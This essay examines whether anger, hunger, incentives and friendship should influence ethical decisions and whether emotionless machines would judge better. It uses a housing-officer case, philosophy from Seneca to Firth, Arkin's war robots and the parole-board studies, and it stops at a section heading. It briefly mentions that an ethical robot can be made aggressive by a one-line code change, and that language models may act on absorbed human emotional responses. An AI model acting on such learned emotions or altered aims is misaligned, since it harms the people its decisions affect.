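# Do anger, stress, hunger, incentives and friendship matter to ethical decisions made by machines?

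## What does it mean for anger, hunger or friendship to matter to a decision?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they decide. A common claim in the field is that a machine could judge better than a person because it does not get angry, tired or hungry, take bribes or fear for its job. This claim groups together different kinds of things. Hunger is a bodily drive, a bribe is an offer of money, and a job is something a person can lose. Friendship, which often appears on the same list, is a relationship between two people. Whether lacking these things makes a machine a better judge depends on how each of them affects a decision.

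### One place, three applicants

A housing officer has one emergency place to give out tonight. She skipped breakfast. An hour ago, on her way to work, a driver forced her off her bicycle and shouted at her, and she is still angry. Three people want the place. One is a woman who has slept in her car with her son since Sunday, after her landlord changed the locks; she is shaking and has not eaten since yesterday. Another is an old friend of the officer, whose lease has run out. The last is a man who quietly offers the officer four hundred pounds for the place. The officer's manager wants the file closed today and will decide next month whether to renew her contract.

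Any of this could change who gets the place, but it does not all enter the decision in the same way.

The officer's hunger and her anger at the driver are states of the decision-maker, the person or system that makes the decision. Both are affective states, a term that covers emotions, moods, stress and bodily drives such as hunger, but not beliefs. The woman is also hungry, and frightened, but hers are the states of an affected person, someone whose interests the decision touches. Whether the officer has eaten doesn't change the strength of any applicant's claim. But the woman's day without food is part of her situation, and an officer who left it out would have misunderstood the file.

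Friendship is harder to place because it is both a feeling and a relationship, and either can exist without the other. Suppose the officer quarrelled with her friend last week and feels only irritation when he walks in. He once drove her to hospital, and she promised to help him if he ever needed it. She still owes him whatever she owed him for these reasons before the quarrel. Now suppose she takes a sudden liking to the man with the money before he mentions it. The warmth is real, but she owes him nothing for it. Even a machine that felt no affection would therefore face the question of whether a relationship can create duties and so justify partiality, which means giving someone more weight because of one's relationship with them. People may well act differently from how they think they should in such cases. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models,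 the programs behind chatbots, favour fairness when they judge what is right but predict that people will act out of loyalty.

The money and the contract are incentives. Each creates a conflict of interest by giving the officer a personal stake in the decision, and so a motive to decide wrongly. Bribery differs from anger because an officer can take four hundred pounds while calm. She may also be afraid for her job. That fear is an affective state, but the threat behind it is not, because the manager controls the contract whether or not she is afraid. This distinction matters for machines, because a system that feels nothing can still have a target to meet, such as a number of files closed per day.

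If the room will stand empty tonight unless someone decides by five o'clock, the officer should take the deadline into account because delay would hurt one of the applicants, not because it would annoy her manager.

### Causes and reasons

Suppose the officer sends the woman away, and a colleague asks why. It may be true that the officer did it because she had missed breakfast and was angry. That would explain the decision without justifying it.

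The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting a certain way. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person acts. An explanatory reason explains what the person did, whether or not it favoured the action and whether or not she had it in mind. A cause helps bring a decision about, while a normative reason helps justify it. The same fact can do both, but often it does only one.

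The encyclopedia's example is a Chancellor, a finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. That motivates her, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax. Similarly, the four-hundred-pound bribe may well interest the housing officer as a private person with rent to pay, but it gives her no reason at all as housing officer. The bribe should not settle the matter even between two applicants whose needs are exactly equal, as it would if it were a weak reason that the woman's need happened to outweigh.

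Emotions are trickier than bribes. The encyclopedia gives the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but no fact favours it (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour a murder). He takes her supposed infidelity, rather than his jealousy, as his reason for acting. The officer's anger at the landlord works in the same way. If asked why she wants the woman to have the place, she will point to the changed locks and the nights in the car rather than her anger. If the story about the locks turns out to be false, that reason is gone, though she may stay just as angry for a while.

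A morally relevant feature is a fact that counts for or against an option, so changing it can rightly change the decision. One example is that the woman's son is sleeping in a car. If she had a sister with a spare room, the officer might rightly choose somebody else. Whether the officer has eaten breakfast is not morally relevant, because it should not affect who gets the place.

Some work in machine ethics builds directly on this notion. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) follows the philosopher John Horty in using rules to link each morally relevant fact to an obligation. For instance, if a person is on a bridge, a rule creates an obligation not to push that person into the water. A housing program built the same way might link "a child has no shelter tonight" to an obligation to house the child, but no designer would include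 a rule about the officer's hunger.

Facts that have no bearing on who should get the place can still bear on whether this officer should be deciding it now. Her hunger is a good reason to eat before she opens the file, and her friendship may be a good reason to hand the file to a colleague. The offer of money is a reason to report the man. It is also weak evidence that he needs the place less, since someone with four hundred pounds to spare could probably pay for a few nights in a cheap hotel.

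### Anger at the driver, anger at the landlord

By the time the officer has heard all three applicants, she has been angry at the driver and at the landlord. Psychologists who study decisions call her anger at the driver incidental, because it comes from something unconnected with the case, and her anger at the landlord integral, because it comes from the case itself. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) uses the wider word "affect" and draws the line slightly differently. It defines incidental affect, such as a mood, as unrelated to the judgement, and integral affect as part of how the person represents the option she is considering. The officer's hunger is not an emotion, but it is incidental under either definition.

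*The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* describes a patient who is afraid because of the diagnosis and also angry about an earlier argument with a spouse. The argument has no bearing on which treatment is better, but the anger can still affect how the patient takes in information about the treatments and what the patient chooses.

In their review *Emotion and Decision Making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) report that incidental anger motivates people to blame others in other situations who had nothing to do with its source, usually without being aware of the carryover. So the officer may think her friend should have looked for a flat sooner. She will take this for a judgement about his lease, and it may even be a fair point. But if she would not have thought of it on a quiet morning, her anger at the driver has influenced the decision. Asking for her reasons will not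 reveal this, because she will sincerely talk about the lease.

An integral emotion can help or mislead a decision, and Lerner and colleagues give examples of both. Anger can motivate people to respond to an injustice, roughly as the officer's anger at the landlord does. Fear of flying is integral to the choice between a plane and a car, but it leads people to drive, which is much more likely to kill them over the same distance. The officer's pity for the woman also comes from the case and could also mislead her, say if her friend is worse off and better at hiding it. Knowing where an emotion comes from establishes only whether it is connected with the case, so somebody still has to check whether it fits the facts.

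In practice, the officer feels both kinds of anger at once. Västfjäll and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had seldom studied the two kinds together, so little was known about their combined effect.

### Which machines

Machines already do work close to the officer's. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a collaboration with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on who should get help with rent first. Using data from January 2012 to August 2023, the researchers built models that predict which tenants will need homelessness services within the next twelve months. They report that the models find such people at least 20 per cent better than simpler methods do, and ten times better than random selection. A model like this doesn't get hungry, and it works only from records, so a woman's shaking at the desk can affect its prediction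 only if somebody has written it down.

Other researchers have studied language models, with advice from community partners on delivering homeless services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examines whether these models are ready to make real-world judgements, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) examines whether they can rank cases.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of machine. The first, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, only has ethical effects. The second has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does because it must pay out the right amount. The third, an explicit ethical agent, can identify the ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. The fourth, a full ethical agent, would also have consciousness and free will, as a normal adult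 does. Moor thinks machine ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, which he says can be advisory software as well as robots. One of his examples, a machine that decides whom to help first after a hurricane, is very close to the housing case.

The simplest candidate is a rule-based adviser, a program that applies rules written by people, such as "a household with a child comes before a household without one". Loyalty or resentment can affect its advice only through those rules or the information someone types in.

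By contrast, developers train a language model to learn from examples instead of writing instructions for each task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, most of it written by people, and the model has to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve later predictions. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for example by having people judge its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The product is an assistant that answers questions. Developers can turn it into an agent by connecting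 it to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface and giving it a goal in ordinary language. A housing agent could open the files, check which rooms are free and send the offer letter itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a section on what such agents ought to do, which is now a research topic of its own.

Anger and hunger may matter to a language model's decisions because the model is trained on human text. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of anger to predict the message. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, thinks it likely that models form representations of many other psychological and physiological states for the same reason. It adds that developers cannot specify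 how an assistant should behave in every situation, and that in the gaps the model may fall back on what it absorbed about human behaviour, including emotional responses. Anthropic is explicit that none of this shows that a language model feels anything. One can check whether anger affects a rule-based adviser's decisions by reading its rules, but checking a language model requires experiments.

### Two questions to keep apart

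For each item in the officer's morning, we can ask whether it should influence the decision-maker and whether the decision-maker should weigh it as a fact of the case.

The officer's own hunger should neither influence the decision nor be weighed in it, at least when the decision is who gets the place. The woman's hunger should be weighed, whether or not the officer feels anything on reading about it. The landlord's conduct should be weighed too, but it is an open question whether being angry about it makes the officer judge better or worse. Whether friendship should influence a decision, and whether it should be weighed, are both disputed. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, early researchers in machine ethics, hold that a robot should recognise feelings but not have them, so on their view it should weigh people's feelings without being influenced by any of its own.

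The usual claim for machines is only about whether states like hunger influence the decision-maker. A program that has never been hungry may give the right weight to the hunger of a woman who has not eaten since yesterday, or it may ignore her hunger.

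## Why might a decision-maker without emotion or self-interest judge better?

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few humans live as flawless moral saints, but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich later proposed that humans, whom he considers genetically hardwired to be immoral, should leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement on them. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two critics of machine ethics, argue that both remarks assume a robot would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and rational in every decision and would never tire.

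To get from there to the conclusion that machines would judge better, one needs four premises:

1. Hunger, anger, stress, fear and personal stakes change people's moral judgements.
2. These changes have no bearing on which judgement is correct.
3. A machine does not have these states, or anything that works in the same way.
4. In every other respect the machine judges as well as the person does.

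If all four are true, the machine judges better.

Psychologists have tried to measure how large the changes in premise 1 are. Most objections concern the other three premises. People who think that emotion is part of good judgement deny premise 2, at least for feelings such as pity for someone in distress. Premise 3 is doubtful for language models, which may have picked up something like emotions from human writing, and for any system with a target to meet. Premise 4, that other things are equal, may also be false. The housing officer's hunger may make her less accurate, but she can see the applicants, unlike a program that works from records.

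Premise 4 also matters because errors can cancel out. Suppose the officer is unfairly suspicious of people who live in cars, and her pity for the woman happens to correct for it. A machine that learned her suspicion but not her pity from her old files would judge worse than she does, even though it had one fewer source of error.

### Seneca on anger

The Roman philosopher Seneca argued against anger in his first-century essay *On Anger*. One of his examples is the commander Gnaeus Piso. When a soldier came back from leave without his companion, Piso assumed he had killed the man and sentenced him to death. The soldier was already stretching out his neck when the companion turned up. The centurion in charge stopped the execution and brought both men back to Piso, who then condemned all three: the soldier because he had already been sentenced, the companion because he had caused that sentence,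 and the centurion because he had disobeyed an order.

Piso's anger was integral, since it came from the case, and it is reasonable to be angry about a murder. But there had been no murder, and when Piso learned this, he stayed angry and found new reasons for it. Seneca argues that an angry judge wants the decision he has already reached to look just, when a reasonable judge would want to reach a just one.

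Aristotle's followers thought that the right amount of anger was useful, because it moves people to defend those they love. Seneca answered that a good man will defend his father out of duty, without needing anger. He rejects even anger at the wrong being judged, which is a much stronger claim than that anger at a rude driver shouldn't affect a housing decision, and it is where premise 2 is most open to dispute. His answer covers how a good man will act once he knows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether a person who never felt anger would notice the wrong as quickly. The example of the father doesn't help with this, because anyone would notice an attack on his own father.

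### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

Later philosophers made the calm judge a standard for everyone else. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith asked people to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, explains how Smith thought people come to imagine this spectator. They grow up judging others and being judged, so they learn to see themselves from outside. Then they notice that real bystanders are often ill informed or have something to gain. Because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has nothing to gain or lose. To that spectator, each of them is, in Smith's words, "but one of the multitude, in no respect better than any other in it". If the housing officer looks at her own morning in this way, she will see that her contract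 renewal is one person's worry among several.

Smith's spectator is impartial, but he has feelings and could not judge without them. Smith used "sympathy" to mean roughly what people now call empathy, which is imagining oneself in another person's situation and feeling something as a result. The spectator imagines coming home to find the locks changed, feels some anger, and compares it with the woman's. He approves of her anger if the two match, and disapproves if hers is far greater than anything he can feel on her behalf. Without sympathy, he would have nothing to compare with her anger. Sympathy also makes him fairer, because feelings are weaker at second hand, and a person who often sees his own anger as it appears to others tends to calm down.

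In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and omnipercipient, meaning that he can vividly imagine every alternative and all its consequences at the same time. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition, in which right acts are those approved by someone who already knows which acts are right.

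A disinterested judge has no leaning towards or against any particular person or thing, while a dispassionate judge has no emotions that could sway him. An officer who calmly takes four hundred pounds for the room is dispassionate but not disinterested. If she takes nothing and has no favourite among the applicants, she is disinterested, even if she is furious with the driver. Firth wanted to exclude emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which are aimed at particular individuals. Summaries of his theory often go further and exclude all emotion, including compassion.

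Firth's observer does not need sympathy because he already sees everyone's situation in complete detail. Ben-Moshe thinks this idealises the observer too much. Firth conceded that any plausible description of the observer would be a partial description of God, and it is hard to see how humans could find out what such a being would feel about a case, or why they should care. *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) objects to the word "dispassionate" in a related theory by Jonathan Harrison, arguing that passion gives a being a motive to act and keeps ethics within human reach.

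The worry about motive is less serious for a machine, since its designers can connect its verdicts to its actions. The worry about knowledge is more serious, because Firth could leave out sympathy only after making his observer omniscient, and no machine is omniscient. A program that has no emotions and only a thin file on each applicant shares the observer's lack of emotion but not the knowledge that made sympathy unnecessary.

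Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers whether software could act as the spectator. He is drawn to the idea because a model can learn from far more varied lives than any one person will encounter. But a model that has learned only from one society will share that society's biases, and its advice may strengthen them. He also thinks that following moral rules isn't enough, because a spectator must understand emotions to sympathise. He judged that the machine-learning models of the time fell well short of this. He would use such a system to supplement a person's judgement where the person knows it is weak.

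### Machines that recognise feelings without having them

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson accept most of the argument for machines. They say that people get so carried away by their emotions that they can no longer follow their own principles. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they add that evolution has led people to favour themselves and their own group, and that designers can build machines without this bias.

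The Andersons still think a machine cannot ignore emotion, because anyone who acts morally has to be sensitive to the suffering of others. For human beings this takes empathy, which they think requires having felt something similar oneself. They see no reason why a machine couldn't learn to take suffering into account without ever having suffered. In the simplest method they describe, for each possible action, the program multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results for everyone and picks the action with the highest total. This sum includes the woman's night in the car as a large negative number, but not the mood of whoever runs the program. The Andersons prefer to work with several duties that can conflict, because a single total can justify sacrificing one person for the rest.

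The Andersons' robot for elderly patients has among its duties respecting a patient's choices and preventing harm, which conflict when a patient asks for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons suggest that the patient's doctor might have asked the robot to contact her if he starts to drink heavily, since this could be a sign that he is becoming depressed. The robot needn't know what depression feels like, but it would fail the patient if it considered only the alcohol and overlooked this possible sign. The Andersons also would not let a machine work without a human in any area where ethicists disagree about the right behaviour.

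In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) took Firth's observer as the model for software that only gives advice. Like the observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would start from the user's own principles and values. The housing officer might tell it that children come first and that promises count, and it would apply both principles to every file in the same way at any time of day. If she told it that friends come first, it would presumably recommend the friend, so it would protect her much less from her values than from her moods.

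Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly hope that AI could help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in their moral judgements, and they use the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. Using AI to advise people is easier to defend than using it to replace them. An adviser doesn't have to meet premise 4's requirement of matching the person in every other respect, because the person is still there to notice what it has missed. It only has to improve her decisions, and she has to be able to tell when to overrule it.

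### Soldiers and robots

The best-known use of the argument concerns war. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* describes his design as one in which the laws of war limit what the robot may do, one part of the program checks each action against those limits, and another part can tighten them after a bad result. Arkin has also worked on a model of guilt for such machines.

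Several of Arkin's reasons concern states that a robot would lack. It would have no anger or frustration to take out on civilians. It would not suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already expect. His example is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. A robot would also have no need to protect itself. If it couldn't tell whether the figure in a doorway was holding a gun, it could wait, whereas a soldier may fire because waiting could kill him.

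That last advantage differs from the others because, although fear may distort the soldier's judgement, the danger to his life is also a real reason to defend himself, which both law and common morality allow. A robot in the same doorway faces an easier case, because nobody dies if it waits too long and gets shot, so it could do better there without being a better judge.

Arkin's evidence about anger comes from a 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq by a US Army mental-health team. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels, as were soldiers who had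 seen a lot of combat compared with those who had seen little.

These figures fit Arkin's argument, but they don't establish that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy combat might produce both. The answers about dignity raise another problem for him, because they express an opinion about what civilians deserve, and a person can hold that opinion calmly. A robot would be free of that opinion only if the people who wrote its rules didn't hold it.

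*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, replies to arguments like Arkin's. It grants that the point about fear and rage has some merit. But it maintains that emotion is also one of the best safeguards against the killing of civilians, because most people find it hard to kill someone they feel for. For instance, soldiers may refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator with an army of robots would not have to worry about that. If this is right, premise 2 fails for compassion even if it holds for rage.

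The report also describes a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running at it and two more with weapons. In this case the problem is with premise 4, because the machine has missed what the soldier saw.

Arkin replied in a 2013 article that a robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the soldiers who now do the job, and that civilians are now treated badly enough to make the attempt worthwhile. He had in mind robots that work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, and he supported a moratorium, rather than a ban, until they could meet that standard. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who compares robots with an ideal soldier, but it does less to answer the point about compassion. A survey of mistreatment, like the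 Army's, can't count the people whom soldiers spared out of pity. Without some estimate of that number, nobody can say whether an army with neither rage nor compassion would kill fewer civilians.

### What would "better" mean?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that machines and people can be compared as moral reasoners. They argue that calling a machine better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one and how anyone could know it. If a machine did discover moral truths that people had missed, people would have to take them on faith. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also regard consistency as a public good only if the moral truths are known in advance. Their example is a self-driving car that goes over a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. People would still disagree about whether this was right even if the car did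 it every time.

Part of the argument survives this objection, because we can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. If the officer would refuse the woman before breakfast and accept her after it, with the same file, then at least one of those decisions is wrong, unless the applicants' claims are exactly equal. Removing the effect of breakfast would prevent that kind of error. It wouldn't prevent errors that stay the same all day, such as a rule that ignores people who sleep in cars, and a consistent machine would repeat those in every case.

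Several of the published replies do not rely on a full theory of moral truth. Alejandro Rosas, one of the eight authors in Poulsen and colleagues, points out that few people would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction, and thinks this is enough agreement to start from. He thinks people fail morally mostly because they are tempted to favour themselves, their relatives and their group, and seldom because they don't know the rules. A machine without those temptations could have what Kant called a holy will, which follows the moral law without inner struggle. Erica Neely, another of the eight, notes that nobody asks people to put off their decisions until ethicists agree. But she expects machines to be no better than people at moral thinking, except perhaps at keeping track of all the factors.

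Formosa and Ryan describe a driver who must either swerve into a tree and die or carry straight on and kill a child. A human has no time to think and acts on instinct, but a self-driving car might have time to take the moral considerations into account. They conclude that the car could act better, and that we can say so without assuming any objective moral truth. The example shows that a machine might have an advantage, but that advantage is speed, since even a driver with no fear would be too slow.

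Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that some philosophers and psychologists consider emotion necessary for moral judgement, which would mean that a machine without emotion judges worse or cannot make moral judgements at all. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions may be essential to good decisions by humans but not to good decisions in general. People might need pity to notice that someone is in trouble, while a machine might notice it in some other way. That is possible, but someone would have to test whether a given machine does.

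Another objection disputes none of the four premises. Even if machines judged better, people who let them make their moral decisions might lose the skill of making those decisions, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins, following Aristotle, count as part of a good life. Formosa and Ryan take the danger seriously, but they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers just so that people could keep making worse choices themselves. Neely doubts that the danger is large, since she still does some arithmetic herself even though she owns a calculator.

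The most sceptical of the eight is Alan Winfield, who builds ethical robots. He wrote in 2019 that the best machines so far were only minimally ethical, and that his own experiments had shown it was a fallacy that robots could resolve dilemmas better than humans. His robots were very simple, so this conclusion does not automatically apply to today's language models. He and a colleague also found that they could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. Whoever makes such a change may well be self-interested, even though the robot is not.

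## How much do hunger, anger and stress change human judgements?

The argument for machine judges starts from the premise that hunger, anger, stress and personal stakes change what people decide. Few people would deny this, but the size of the effect matters and is hard to measure. A judge who refuses a request at noon may do so because she is hungry or because the request is weak. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by searching court records for patterns that the cases themselves don't explain, and by making people angry, disgusted or stressed in a laboratory before asking for their judgement.

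### The Israeli parole boards

The most famous evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average, and their two boards handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. Nearly four-fifths of the rulings were on parole, and the rest on matters such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two breaks, one for a sandwich and fruit in the late morning and one for lunch, divided the day into three sessions.

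The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session. The share gradually fell to nearly zero, then returned to about 65 per cent after the meal. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime, earlier prison terms, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme arranged. Surprisingly, the seriousness of the crime made no clear difference to the rulings.

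Nobody on the boards seems to have noticed this pattern. The researchers asked 16 board members which of three possible patterns, including the one in the data, fitted the judges' decisions. Fifteen said the order of cases made no difference, and the other chose the reverse of the true pattern.

The fall to zero is partly due to how the researchers drew their graph. Some sessions had only two cases and others more than twenty, so only the longer sessions had a twelfth or thirteenth case, and the last points on the curve are based on just a few rulings. In the supplement to their article, Danziger and colleagues say that the fall would have been about 45 percentage points, rather than 65, if they had plotted only 80 per cent of the cases in each session instead of 95 per cent.

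The researchers also claimed less about hunger than people who cite them usually do. They did not measure hunger and had no record of the judges' moods. Every break combined food with rest, so they could not tell which of the two mattered. They suggested that mental fatigue leads judges to take the easy option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusals were quicker, averaging 5.21 minutes against 7.37 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. When the researchers analysed the minutes and the number of cases since the break together, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. Hunger should grow with the minutes, however many cases a judge hears, so this result hints that hunger was not the cause. It is only a hint because the two measures rise together so closely.

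### The order of the cases

The result depends on prisoners heard at the end of a session having cases as strong as those heard at the start. Danziger and colleagues believed they did, because the order of cases usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and because the judge knew nothing about the next case when she decided to stop for food.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this within months in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They examined data from the original study, gathered 227 further decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed participants in the hearings, including three lawyers and a judge. They learned that a board tries to finish all the prisoners from one prison before it takes a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually come last in the session. About a third of the prisoners in their data had no lawyer, and these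 prisoners succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who had one. So if a judge hears all the prisoners with lawyers first and the others last, the success rate will drop from 35 to 15 per cent even if she feels the same throughout. They also suspected that a lawyer with several clients would present the strongest case first, which would make the drop steeper.

The original researchers, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), answered in the same journal with *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*. They maintained that the data did not support the claims about prisons or lawyers. When they added legal representation to their analysis, the order of cases and the meal breaks still predicted the rulings. They also thought too few lawyers had several clients for this to matter.

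In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Münster, finds the reply too vague. He points out that the researchers knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the 50 days. They also did not report how much the effect shrank once they allowed for lawyers, which would be the most useful figure. Their reply makes it likely that some effect remained after the correction, but it could have been much smaller than 65 points.

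### A judge who never gets hungry

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated what the graph would look like if the judge were perfectly rational. The simulated judge heard 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 per cent deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation. She worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, and if the next case would take her past the limit, she took her break before hearing it. She didn't need to know how the case would end, only roughly how long it would take, which she might guess from the thickness of the file.

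Suppose a judge has five minutes left before a break. Of every 100 cases that could come next, 36 are favourable to the prisoner and 64 unfavourable. Only 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit into five minutes, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. So about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable cases would fit, and only about 13 per cent of the cases she hears at this point are favourable. The other 66 or so wait until after the break. About 32 of those, or 48 per cent, are favourable, so the first prisoner of the next session has a better chance than usual.

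The same calculation for other amounts of remaining time gives these results (with the percentages worked out before rounding):

| Minutes left before the break | Favourable cases that fit (out of 36) | Unfavourable cases that fit (out of 64) | Favourable share of the cases she hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| 10 | 33 | 63 | 34% |
| 7 | 15 | 52 | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 29 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 6% |

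The judge never gets tired, and every prisoner gets the same ruling he would have got at any other hour. The success rate still falls with each place in the queue and jumps after the break, because cases late in a session tend to come up when little time remains.

Glöckner does not claim that this explains everything. His simulated sessions start with about 45 per cent favourable rulings, while the real ones started with 65. The real judges were also generous first thing in the morning, and he doubts that boards often hold a case over to another day. His account also works only if somebody can guess the length of the next case, but Danziger and colleagues report that the judges knew nothing about that case beforehand.

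He therefore tried a version in which the judge cannot guess how long a case will take and stops once she has passed her limit. The curve was flat until he copied two features of the original study: a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the one before, and the researchers' omission of the last 5 per cent of cases. A session that runs over its limit tends to end on a long case, and long cases more often get favourable rulings, so leaving out the last cases removes a disproportionate number of them. This alone produced a fall of roughly 15 points. Glöckner concludes that time management could explain a fall of between 15 and 45 points.

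He had reason to be suspicious from the start because the effect was so large. Psychologists often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and call the result *d*. By convention a *d* of 0.8 is large, and a fall from 65 to 5 per cent corresponds to a *d* of 1.96. Chatziathanasiou quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who compares this to the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands. Lakens writes that if hunger affected people this much, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

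Laboratory studies of mental fatigue have found no effect close to that size. When 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on a total of 2,142 people, they found an effect of *d* = 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. A morning of parole hearings may well be more tiring than a laboratory task, as Glöckner allows, but it would have to be far more tiring to explain the difference.

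### New data from the same boards

Glöckner could not check his explanation against the original records because the people who supplied them did not let the researchers share them. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyses a second set of records from the same setting, covering 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate in these data falls from about 60 per cent to about 30 within a session, roughly half the original drop. After adjustment for the features of the case, each later place in the queue lowers a prisoner's chance of success by an estimated 1.38 percentage points, so the tenth prisoner's chance is about 12 points lower than the first's. Prisoners with a lawyer had an 18-point better chance than similar prisoners without one.

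Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners without lawyers tend to come later. But Meier and colleagues find the effect of order both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, so the lawyers can't be the whole explanation. They also test Glöckner's explanation, that judges put off long cases until after the break. If they did, sessions should begin with longer cases than they end with, and in these data they don't. The effect is smaller but still substantial when the researchers leave out the last three cases of every session, and about the same size when they leave out the last five minutes.

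This makes it hard to dismiss the effect as an artefact, though it is not an independent replication. Two of the four authors also wrote the 2011 study, the rulings come from the same parole system, and the work is a discussion paper, which economists use to circulate preliminary results. The researchers did not try to find out whether fatigue, mood or hunger was responsible. They used the order of cases to study how early release affects prisoners. If luck in the queue decides who gets out early, comparing lucky and unlucky prisoners shows that effect. They found that each later place in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. If this is right, the extra refusals late in a session were worse decisions, at least in terms of reoffending.

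Results from other professions are mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* concerns credit officers at a bank, whose approvals dipped around midday. Software assigned the loan applications, so nobody could arrange them by difficulty. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect among nurses on a Swedish medical helpline. They had fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to find a pattern by trying many analyses. Meier and colleagues mention a study by Plonsky and others of asylum judges, in which applicants heard earlier in the day did worse than later ones.

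### Fasting, football and the weather

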